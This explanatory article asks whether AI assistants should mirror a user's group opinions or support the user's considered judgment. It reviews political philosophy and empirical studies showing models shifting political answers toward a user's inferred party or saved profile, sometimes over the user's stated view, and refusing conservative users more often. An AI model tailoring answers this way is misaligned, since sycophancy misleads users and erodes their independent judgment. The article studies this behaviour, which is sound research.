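# Should AI assistants mirror the opinions of a user's group or serve the user's considered judgments?

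## What is the difference between a group's opinion and a considered judgment?

AI assistants are conversational systems built on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. People use them for homework and recipes, but also ask them about abortion, immigration and taxes, where citizens disagree and no reference book settles the matter. On such questions, an assistant can shift its answer toward the opinion the user holds or probably holds, which is known as mirroring, or it can set out the arguments to help the user decide. Developers favor one or the other, deliberately or by default, when they train an assistant and write its instructions. Which they should favor depends partly on evidence about how opinions form and change, and partly on an old dispute in political philosophy over whether respecting people means going by the preferences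 they have or the ones they would have on reflection.

An American user might mention being a Democrat in their twenties and then ask an assistant whether the government should pay every adult $1,000 a month, a policy known as a universal basic income. Party and age are identity cues, meaning they describe who the user is but not the user's opinion of the payment. The assistant could give at least five different answers.

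1. The group's modal answer, meaning the answer that more members of the group choose than any other. Most young Democrats favor the payment, so the assistant answers yes and gives the reasons supporters usually give.
2. The user's own stated opinion, echoed back. For this the user must have stated one. Suppose they wrote last month that cash with no conditions attached is a waste of public money. The assistant now answers that the payment would be wasteful.
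3. A balanced answer, which presents the main positions fairly and endorses none. It would describe the appeal of an income floor that nobody has to apply for. It would also give the cost: $12,000 a year for more than 250 million adults comes to over $3 trillion, before any savings on other programs.
4. The assistant's own reasoned view, meaning the conclusion the model generates from the arguments alone, whoever is asking. It might be that a smaller payment to poor households does more good per dollar, and a retired Republican would get the same reply.
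5. Help toward the user's considered judgment. The assistant asks what the user wants the payment to achieve, supplies facts they lack, puts the best objection to whichever side they lean toward, and leaves the verdict to them.

The word "own" in the fourth answer needs some care. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity, and view models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in designing them. Even if they are right, an answer that depends on who is asking still differs from one that doesn't.

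In this example the modal answer is yes, the echo is no, the reasoned view is "something smaller", and the balanced answer contains no verdict. Nobody, including the user, knows the user's considered judgment yet. With a different user, several of these might coincide, and a single reply would not show which one the assistant was giving. For example, a plain "yes" to a young Democrat could be the group's answer, an echo or a reasoned conclusion. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the cue while keeping the question fixed.

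"Mirror or reason" combines choices that people can make separately. A person might object to an assistant guessing their views from their party but not mind it relying on what they say they believe. Another might want to hear a machine's arguments but not its verdict.

### What a survey of the group measures

A group's opinion is a distribution of answers, with some percentage of members for a position and some against. Santurkar and colleagues build these distributions from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, had asked its survey panel. For each question, they add up the answers of everyone in a demographic group, weighting respondents to correct for sampling bias. Reporting only the most common answer leaves out the rest of the distribution. The researchers found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, did roughly this. Its answers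 put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent, a level of agreement that no real group of voters shows.

Gilberstadt (2020), in *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income*, reported a Pew survey of 11,001 adults about the $1,000 payment. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 66 percent favored it, but only a third of the group strongly favored it. Adults under 30 favored it by 67 to 33 percent. Support was much higher among Democrats aged 18 to 34 than among older ones, so the most common answer in the user's group is clearly yes, although a third of Democrats overall did not give that answer.

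The size of the majority also depends on how the pollster words the question. *American Attitudes on Welfare, Waste, Crime, and the Political Environment* (Arm and Abramson, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,121 likely voters for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The pollsters gave no sum but told respondents that the policy would need significant government funding. Democrats supported it by 51% to 33%, and voters under 35 by 49% to 30%. The wording probably explains some of the gap between the two polls, but not all of it, because they were conducted six years apart and used different kinds of samples.

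In the same 2026 poll, 80 percent of voters, with majorities in every demographic and political subgroup, preferred government benefits that people can spend only on things like food or housing over unrestricted cash. A basic income is unrestricted cash, so Democrats as a group lean toward the policy and against the form it takes. Individual Democrats may still be consistent, because the two majorities could consist largely of different people. But nobody has to reconcile a group's answers to separate questions, whereas a person working out what they think about the payment has to reconcile their own. They may decide that a universal grant is different from poverty relief, or that they were wrong about one of the two.

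### Two senses of "considered judgment"

The American philosopher John Rawls established the term "considered judgment" in moral theory with a 1951 article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, and *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to know which moral judgments should be used to test an ethical theory. Under the 1951 conditions, the person judging must not stand to gain or suffer by the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts and given each side a fair hearing, and must feel sure of the result. They must also have reached it without consciously applying an ethical principle, since otherwise the judgment could not serve as independent evidence for that principle. The 1971 conditions are looser. They exclude judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain. The remaining judgments, such as the conviction that religious intolerance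 is unjust, are the most likely to show a person's moral capacities working properly. The theorist then proposes principles, compares them with these judgments, and revises whichever side seems weaker until the two fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) treats the confidential answers that participants give at the end as their considered judgments, which can therefore be counted. The organizers do not ask the group to agree.

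Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, list five requirements for the discussion. Participants should support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, answer arguments with counterarguments, talk and listen civilly, and judge arguments on their merits, regardless of who makes them. Every view with substantial support in the population should get attention. Fishkin and Luskin contrast this with an ordinary poll, where the typical respondent has hardly thought about the question before being asked.

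The two senses lead to different results in the running example. A user in their twenties who would collect $12,000 a year stands to gain, so their approval is suspect by Rawls's test. The test also disqualifies many other people, since nearly every American would either gain money or help to pay. Fishkin's procedure includes people with a stake in the outcome. It also counts participants with weak opinions, such as one who ends the weekend at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas Rawls would drop a judgment made with little confidence. They differ because Rawls wanted inputs to a moral theory that could later overturn them, while Fishkin wanted survey results showing what a sample of citizens thinks after a proper chance to consider the issue.

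Those results are still a group's opinions. Stanford News' *Stanford students put deliberative democracy into action* describes a deliberative poll on this policy of 617 people aged 18 to 29, about 60 percent of them Democrats. The sample was not nationally representative, but its members resemble the user fairly closely. About 60 percent supported the $1,000 grants beforehand and 57 percent did afterwards. Participants had asked where the money would come from, whether wealthy people needed it, and why the sum should be the same in places with very different living costs. An assistant that presented the 57 percent result as the user's likely conclusion would still be mirroring a group, although a better-informed one.

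Many people may have changed their opinions even though the net change was small. Fishkin and Luskin report that in every deliberative poll some participants shift one way and some the other, so the net change is only what remains after those shifts offset each other.

Support for a policy can differ more between polls than it does before and after deliberation. *America in One Room*, the summary of a 2019 deliberative poll of 523 registered voters, reports that support for a universal basic income fell from 17 percent to 10 percent over a weekend of deliberation, with most of the drop among Democrats. A year later, Pew found 45 percent support among all adults. Part of the gap may be because the 2019 participants rated proposals on a 0-to-10 scale, which let people with no firm view choose the midpoint.

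In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) distinguish two criteria for representing a public. Under the mirror criterion, citizens must be able to recognize themselves in the representation. The reflective criterion says that citizens should have examined their aspirations among conflicting values before they are represented. Revel and Pénigaud also point out that the public's considered judgment is hypothetical, since the public at large never deliberated.

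For a single user, "considered judgment" has to mean the view that this person holds, or would hold, after relevant information, opposing arguments and time to reflect. This definition is more personal than Fishkin's percentages and less restrictive than Rawls's evidence. The "would hold" part is difficult to apply because an assistant can look up what young Democrats think, or reread what the user wrote last month, but has no record of a conclusion the user has not reached.

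### How the user's identity gets into the answer

Users may tell an assistant about themselves directly ("as a Democrat, I..."). Many assistants also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model works from, often where the user can't see them. Word choice, such as "undocumented" or "illegal" for immigrants, can also hint at a user's politics without the user meaning it to. The model generates its reply from all of this text, so a saved note reading "Democrat, 24" can change the odds of every word in the reply, even when the question is about something else. None of this information amounts to a request for the group's opinion, unlike an instruction to answer as a Democrat would.

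How the model responds to a cue depends largely on preference training. Developers generate two or more responses to the same request and ask human raters which they prefer. They use many such comparisons to train a second model that can score any response, then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers replace part of the human rating with models that imitate raters.

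In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))), where s is the score. Suppose 66 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favor of the $1,000 payment and 34 prefer one against it. The fitted scores then differ by the logarithm of 66/34, about 0.66. Training pushes the assistant toward the favorable answer for everybody, and the 34 raters' preferences only narrow the gap between the scores. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits models to an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds that pooled preferences may build a consensus set of values into a model even where institutions differ.

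If the raters can see who is asking, their scores may also depend on the asker, with one answer scoring higher for Democrats and another for Republicans. Ratings don't record why someone liked a response, so they don't distinguish a preference for the better argument from a preference for hearing one's own view. This leaves room for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

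### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, and their terms are the most widely used for describing what an assistant might do about disagreement.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. For the $1,000 question, this gives something close to the balanced answer. Deciding which answers fall within the range is hard, and a careless choice makes weak positions look more credible than they are. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Developers can train for this directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement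 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gets a single small model to produce several perspectives in one reply.

A *steerably pluralistic* model can take on a given perspective, whether a philosophy, a value or a population, and answer faithfully from within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes the word "faithfully". If an assistant's answer changes when the user mentions being a Democrat, the cue has an effect, but the new answer may still be a caricature of what Democrats think. Sorensen and colleagues warn of stereotyping when the attribute is too broad, and note that members of a population may disagree. On a strict reading, being faithful to young Democrats would therefore mean reporting how their opinions divide, including minority views, rather than giving only the most common answer.

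A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. If 66 percent of Democrats say yes to a question, the model answers yes 66 percent of the time. This is useful for piloting a survey or simulating an electorate, but it makes little sense for one person in one conversation. If the other 34 percent say no, an assistant that answers at random in these proportions will agree with a randomly chosen Democrat about 55 percent of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), while one that always answers yes will agree 66 percent of the time. Neither method involves finding out what the user thinks.

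All three definitions concern the model's output. Sorensen and colleagues hope that seeing several views will encourage people to deliberate, but the definition of Overton pluralism doesn't require this. A model could meet it by listing every reasonable position on the $1,000 payment, even if the user stopped reading after finding their own opinion in the first line. To learn whether the assistant had helped that user toward a considered judgment, someone would have to ask the user, preferably a week later, for the best argument against their view.

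## Do assistants change their answers to suit the user's group?

In early work on this question, Santurkar and colleagues turned their Pew questions into a dataset called OpinionQA and used it to compare nine models, from OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, with 60 American demographic groups. Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of a model's distribution of answers would have to move, and how far along the list of options, to match the group's. On a question with four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model that always picks the first option is one step from a group that always picks the second, and three steps from a group that always picks the last. Dividing each distance by the largest possible distance, three steps, and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 0.67 and 0.

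Without any information about a user, the models matched the American public on most topics about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback also seemed to change whose opinions the models reflected. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, had a match score of 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal Americans. The later text-davinci-003, which had it, scored 0.66 with very conservative Americans and 0.71 with very liberal ones. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group, the simplest kind of group alignment, usually improved the match, but only modestly. Models still represented people over 65 and Mormons poorly.

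OpinionQA did not show what a model does when a user mentions a group without asking for that group's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave a reason to expect that its answers would shift somewhat. They found that assistants often dropped correct answers when a user questioned those answers. They also found that the human raters whose judgments developers use in preference training were more likely to favor a response that matched the user's views. Raters can't be the only cause, because the model tracked in the study already showed the behavior before it began to learn from their ratings.

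### Changing only who asks

Researchers who audit models for political bias usually pose a fixed questionnaire and place the answers on a left–right scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, suspected that the result depends partly on who the model infers is asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the questions from two political quizzes and 1,540 items from Pew surveys. They then added a sentence before each quiz question and each of the 500 Pew items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said the same for a progressive Democrat. The questions and answer options stayed the same, and the models were told to answer with a single letter. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

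Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether the model's answer to each Pew item was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. When nothing preceded the question, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 items. When a conservative Republican asked, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. When a progressive Democrat asked, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent, a gain of 10 to 17 points.

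The shift toward Republicans' answers was eight times the shift toward Democrats' when measured as average Wasserstein distance, but closer to three times when measured in percentage points. The eightfold ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the questions, the average change in distance from Democrats' answers under the progressive cue was zero.

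Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the asymmetry to a ceiling effect. A model that already gives the Democratic answer on three-quarters of the items has little room to move left. The progressive cue could move answers by at most 23 to 30 points and moved them about half that far, while the conservative cue could move them by 70 to 77 points and moved them 40 to 80 percent of that distance. Relative to the room available, the two cues differ much less. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right when the asker was a Republican (a correlation of 0.80), which they read as accommodation to the asker. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six models, and if all six had ended up in the same place for any reason, the one that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

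Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", using the 30 most partisan items. With no cue about who was asking, the models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time. This rose to 87 percent when the asker was a progressive Democrat and fell to 19 percent when the asker was a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the person behind an uncued question, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because the question was multiple choice. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the left lean that audits find comes from models accommodating an imagined auditor.

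Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. The models placed the imagined asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly the middle. Introducing the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers only about 0.03 to the right, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same items. If the lean were mainly meant to suit an academic, it should have shrunk more for a retiree. Also, a model asked what someone wants to hear may just name the answer it would give anyway. The effect of the explicit cue is much better established than this explanation of the default lean.

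Because of the ceiling, the model's answer may change very little when the young Democrat asking about the $1,000 payment mentions their party. The model could still be mirroring, but detecting it would require comparing that answer with the one it gives a Republican.

### When the label and the opinion disagree

That user had also written that unconditional cash is a waste of public money, so their party and their stated opinion suggest different answers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two separately and together. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas, each with an invented news item containing evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers earn 20 percent more, and 12 percent of small businesses move operations to cheaper areas nearby. Thirteen models gave an opinion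 on the news in at most 200 words. They answered with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political type, with a first-person argument for one side, and with both. Three language models, including two of the 13 being tested, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the type described, although the user in that condition had expressed no opinion on the news and the models had to infer the likely one. The descriptions summarized the nine groups in Pew's 2021 political typology, including their positions. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions restrictive views on abortion and strong support for Donald Trump. Such a description gives a model much more information about a user's likely opinions than a party name, an age or a religion would.

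Fu and colleagues compared models by the gap between each model's average scores under right-leaning and left-leaning cues. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points with the description and −5.2 with the argument. The negative gap means that the model moved away from the opinion the user stated. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gaps were 4.6 and 10.3. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, so the models most responsive to identity tended to be the least responsive to opinions. Kimi would have done well on a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions.

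One plausible reason is that the two behaviors involve different steps. A model can follow a stated opinion by agreeing with the text in the prompt, but to follow an identity it has to guess what such a person thinks and then lean toward that guess. Training a model to resist users' assertions could reduce the first behavior without affecting the second, because a description of the user contains no claim about the question. Fu and colleagues did not test this, and the position of the text in the prompt could also explain the difference. They put the description in the system prompt, where developers give standing instructions, and the argument in the user's message. A model that gives the system prompt more weight would look more sensitive to identity. When they swapped the positions for two models, on 30 items each, both effects remained. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation,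 but it could still account for some of the differences among the 13 models.

With both the description and the argument present, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model. The separate shifts add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts, probably because the signals overlap. A conservative argument adds little information about the politics of a user already described as a staunch conservative. Shifts were smaller when the description and argument disagreed, but this explains only part of the shortfall, because the combined shift was less than the sum even when they agreed.

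The cases where a user's identity and opinion conflict are the most relevant to the Democrat who dislikes the payment. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. Identity may sometimes override a stated opinion, but it is unclear how often, because GPT-4.1 wrote the users' arguments in character and didn't always argue the side it was given. For example, one supposedly right-leaning story about parental leave, told by a left-wing user, ends by calling for paid leave as a right. In a case like that, a model that seems to ignore the user's opinion is actually following it. The judges also agreed with each other least when identity and opinion conflicted.

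A user may find this kind of tailoring hard to spot. The judges found that replies left out one side's facts 9 percent of the time with no user information, 20 percent with a description and 28 percent with an argument. A description therefore moved the verdict with fewer visible signs of one-sidedness than an argument did. Giving the assistant a political persona changed its starting position but hardly changed how far a user could move it in the five models that Fu and colleagues tested this way.

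### Political labels and demographic traits

An assistant might know more about a user than their party and ideology. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared ideology with race, gender, age and education. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic in every country. Before each survey question they placed a short biography, such as that of a liberal Black man in his 40s with a secondary education. Varying the five traits gave 2,700 biographies. Eight of the models returned enough usable answers to analyze.

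All eight assistants shifted their answers toward the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Ideology accounted for 10 to 37 percent of the variation in answers that the other factors left unexplained, and no other trait accounted for more than 2 percent. The table gives the estimates of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. Positive numbers mean that answers moved in the same direction as they did for liberal users.

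| Comparison | Shift in points, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|
| Liberal rather than neutral | +0.46 to +0.90 |
| Conservative rather than neutral | −0.16 to −0.63 |
| Non-binary person rather than man | +0.03 to +0.28 |
| Woman rather than man | −0.01 to +0.15 |
| Black rather than White | −0.03 to +0.15 |
| Postgraduate degree rather than secondary education | +0.01 to +0.14 |
| Age 20 rather than 40 | −0.01 to +0.06 |

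"Conservative" states no opinion on gun control, so it counts as an identity cue, but it summarizes many opinions. A user's age or education is a much weaker guide to their opinions. On this evidence, an assistant's response to "Democrat, 24" depends mostly on "Democrat," even though age predicts opinion on some questions. In Pew's survey on the $1,000 payment, for example, adults under 30 were in favor by two to one. The models were therefore responding to political information rather than reproducing the opinions of demographic groups in general. However, most of the biographies also included whether the user was liberal or conservative, so the other traits may have added less information.

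Users can convey political information through their wording, without describing themselves. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also swapped loaded terms within a question, such as aid to "the Ukrainian government" or "the Kiev regime". This moved answers by 0.74 points on average. Answers switched sides of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 percent for closed models. Some of this may be a reasonable response to content. The two Ukraine questions also called the war either an "unprovoked invasion" or a "special military operation", and whether an invasion was provoked bears on whether to send aid.

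In six of the eight models Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, liberal users shifted the answers more than conservative users did, the reverse of what Törnberg and Schimmel found. Different starting points probably explain part of this. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured shifts from the answers given to an ideologically neutral user, which may be closer to the middle and leave more room to move left. The two experiments also used different labels, questions and models. Answers moved toward the user's side in both experiments, but neither asymmetry seems to hold for assistants in general.

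Identity also affected whether users got an answer. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 percent of questions from conservative users and 16.2 percent from liberal ones. For Llama 4 Scout the figures were 13.5 and 3.1 percent.

### Did the prompts ask for a tailored answer?

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous. Literally, it describes the user and asks for the model's view. But people often start a prompt with "As a lawyer" to assign the model a role, and someone who mentions their party before a policy question may well want the answer to take it into account. A model that changes its answer might therefore be following the user's request.

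Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following probably contributes to the shifts, but argue that it can't fully explain them. They cite the models' guesses about what the asker wants to hear, and the larger shifts in models that started further left. Neither argument rules out instruction-following as the full explanation. A model can guess what the default asker wants to hear and still treat the Republican preamble as an instruction. And a model that followed the instruction perfectly would give the conservative answer wherever it started, so the models that started furthest left would still shift most.

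Their less prominent variants are more persuasive evidence that answers shift even without a request for tailoring. In one, the asker is a researcher studying policy attitudes at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The description doesn't request a conservative answer, but the answers still moved right, by a smaller amount. The biographies that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used are also plain statements about the user, followed by an ordinary survey question. Fu and colleagues come closest to requesting tailoring, since they tell the model in the system prompt that it is "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". Because the shift appears with and without such a request, instruction-following probably increases it but doesn't cause it. A useful further test would be to tell the model to disregard the description and measure how much of the shift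 remains.

The answer format is a more serious limit, because a model that must return one letter or a rating cannot give a balanced answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced a usable rating for only 59 percent of the biography prompts, mostly because it instead wrote an overview of the issue, which many people would consider the best reply to a contested question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of that analysis. These experiments show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would give an ordinary user a verdict.

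### How far can judge models be trusted?

Fu and colleagues let the models write prose but used language models to score it. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' average score correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of three people from the researchers' lab. That is high enough to detect a general direction but too low to trust the score of any single reply. One published reply says that well-intentioned air-quality rules can burden small businesses, and suggests a compromise that includes support for them. The judges gave it +8.5, in the band for text that explicitly puts right-leaning values first, though most readers would call it mildly conservative. If the judges exaggerate to the same degree in every condition, comparisons between conditions still hold, but a shift of 7 points may be less dramatic than it sounds.

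Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also used judges for their free-text questions on wording, with better results. The judges' median score correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on 200 replies. Average shifts barely depended on which judge did the scoring, but the share of answers that switched sides ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on the judge, among models with downloadable weights. This share varied more because a small difference in scoring can push a reply across the midpoint.

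Törnberg and Schimmel worked from letters, and the biography results come from the tested models' own ratings, so the central finding doesn't depend on judges.

### Saved memory and personal details

Few users state their party before every question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by collecting two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked models to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, once with a student's conversation history and once without. The students saw both versions in random order and rated how close each was to their own politics.

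The history made no significant difference on average. Ratings rose only where the model could work out the student's politics, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. By the students' own assessments, GPT 4.1 Mini guessed their politics at least fairly well in 71 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45 percent. The effect and the sample were both small, but the effect appeared even though no student had named a party or asked for a particular slant. As in the biography experiment, the political information was what mattered.

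Jain and colleagues tested saved memory on personal advice, not politics. They posed dilemmas adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted replies that suggested the person was not at fault. Adding a short profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the share of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain why it had more effect than the full conversations. The length of the added text also matters. For Llama 4 Scout, adding conversations unrelated to the student raised the share by 15 points.

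Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles containing demographics and personality traits but no politics. A judge model compared replies written with and without a profile. When users asked for advice, the replies with a profile were more emotionally validating in 66 percent of comparisons but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent, so a profile generally made replies more likely to question that framing. The effect reversed in debates. When a user simply stated agreement or disagreement, the replies with a profile were more open to the user's position in 70 percent of comparisons.

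Kelley and Riedl write in their abstract that demographic information alone does not drive the effects, but their own control suggests that it can. With one Qwen model, demographics alone made the reply more open to a disagreeing user in 83.5 percent of comparisons, almost as often as a full profile did, while neutral filler text made no difference. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that age, race and education hardly matter, but they compared one kind of user with another and measured which side the answer moved to. Kelley and Riedl compared some description with none and measured how accommodating the reply was. Both results can hold if almost any personal detail makes a model more deferential but only political details change which side its answer moves to. With the saved note "Democrat, 24", the age might then soften how the assistant disagrees, and the party might change whether it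 disagrees.

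## How well does a group's opinion predict what one member thinks?

An assistant that changes its answer after reading "Democrat" is in effect guessing one person's opinion from a group's. Suppose two groups of equal size each split 60 to 40 on a policy, one in favor and the other against. Overall opinion is even, so someone who knows nothing about a person guesses right half the time. Someone who knows the person's group can guess its majority view and be right 60 percent of the time, which is 10 more correct guesses in every 100 but still leaves 40 wrong.

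Pew's figures imply that knowing someone is a Democrat raises the accuracy of the best guess about their view of the $1,000 payment from about 55 percent to 66 percent. That guess is wrong about the same third of Democrats every time the subject comes up.

Statisticians often measure the link between a person's group and their answer by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer and 100 percent if it predicts the answer perfectly. In the 60/40 example, the correlation between group and answer is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the share of variance explained is the square of that, or 4 percent. This figure describes the same situation as the 60 percent majority, though it makes the group seem a much less useful guide.

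### Five issues at once

Suppose a group has a 60 percent majority on each of five issues, and knowing a member's view on one issue doesn't help predict their views on the others. The chance that a member holds all five majority views is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. That combination is the most common of the 32 possible, so it is the best single guess about a member's views, but it is wrong for about 92 percent of members.

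People's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated, which changes the result. If the same people formed the majority every time, 60 percent of the group would hold all five majority views. For an intermediate case, suppose the group has two equal wings. Members of one wing independently take the majority view on each issue with 90 percent probability, and members of the other do so with 30 percent probability. Each issue still has a 60 percent majority, the correlation between any two answers is 0.375, and about 30 percent of members hold all five majority views. If the makeup of the majority varies enough from issue to issue, there could be no member who holds all five.

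When members' opinions on different issues are correlated, a user's statement about one issue is better evidence of their views on others. Out of 100 members in the two-wing group, 40 dissent on a given issue, and 35 of those belong to the second wing. Someone who dissents once therefore has a 37.5 percent chance of sharing the majority view on the next issue, so the best guess is that they will dissent again, even though group membership alone would predict that they agree with the majority.

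Actual parties have more than two wings. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorts Americans into nine groups, with conflicting values behind the partisan divide. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests artificial people built from group totals, ignoring the links between answers. It takes 100 questions from each of two American surveys and measures how far the hardest-to-match real respondents are from their nearest artificial counterpart. A score of 1 means the artificial sample comes as close as another sample of real people would.

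Drawing each answer independently from the group's totals gave scores of 1.16 and 1.25 on the two surveys, where lower is better, even though the totals for every question were right. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Six language models answering as a person with given traits scored between 1.20 and 1.37, worse than the independent draws. The comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they used for scoring. Using stronger models and longer answer histories brought some language-model results level with the independent draws or slightly ahead, but none did as well as the statistical model that reproduced the correlations.

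### How much do demographic traits explain?

How well a group's opinion predicts a member's depends heavily on the question. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's answers their personal profiles explain. When people rated whether posts were toxic, polite or ironic, the profiles never explained more than 10.6 percent. For the 2012 presidential vote they explained 72 percent, which is as informative as knowing which of two equal groups a person belongs to when one splits 92 to 8 and the other 8 to 92. For other questions in the same election survey, they explained 66 percent for approval of the president's handling of the economy, 33 percent for same-sex marriage and 22 percent for immigration checks on suspects. The vote profiles included political attitudes and behavior, so age, race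 or religion alone would explain less.

Europeans' attitudes look harder to predict. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) examined 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Within a country, age, gender, education, income and left–right placement together had a median correlation of 0.21 with people's answers, which means they explained about 4 percent of the variance. The highest correlation was 0.47. Even with left–right placement included, the typical answer is about as predictable as in the 60/40 example.

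Demographic traits add even less to a prediction once some of a person's opinions are known. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven language models with downloadable weights eight of a survey respondent's answers and had them predict others. Adding 15 demographic facts about the respondent reduced the median model's prediction error by 3 percent on a Pew survey about economic inequality and by 1 percent on a survey about national identity. A statistical model fitted to human answers gained even less from these facts, so the language models were not simply failing to use them.

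### When a model follows the label

The language models nevertheless relied heavily on the record, and a respondent's own answers did little to offset a false one. Wang, Shan and Ku also paired each respondent's eight answers with a randomly chosen stranger's record. In the real survey, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account. With the mismatched records, the median model predicted a 51-point gap between respondents labeled with those two incomes and a 2-point gap between respondents who really had them.

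These were survey predictions, and an assistant may weigh information about a user differently in conversation. But Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations, where some models moved toward the views associated with the user's described identity even while the user argued the other side. An assistant could give more weight to a saved note reading "Democrat" than to several remarks the user makes about wasted public money.

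Following the label would do less damage if models represented each group accurately. With the right record in the prompt, the differences between groups in the median model's answers were about a fifth of their real size. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 percent of the differences in attitudes, compared with 92 and 77 percent for the statistical model. Some differences were reversed. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so. Larger models did better, but even the best, including commercial ones, reproduced about 60 percent of all the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 82 percent for the statistical model.

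*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports worse results from a Korean comparison. Model personas matched the direction of 49 of 110 opinion gaps between demographic groups and reversed 51, with ten ties.

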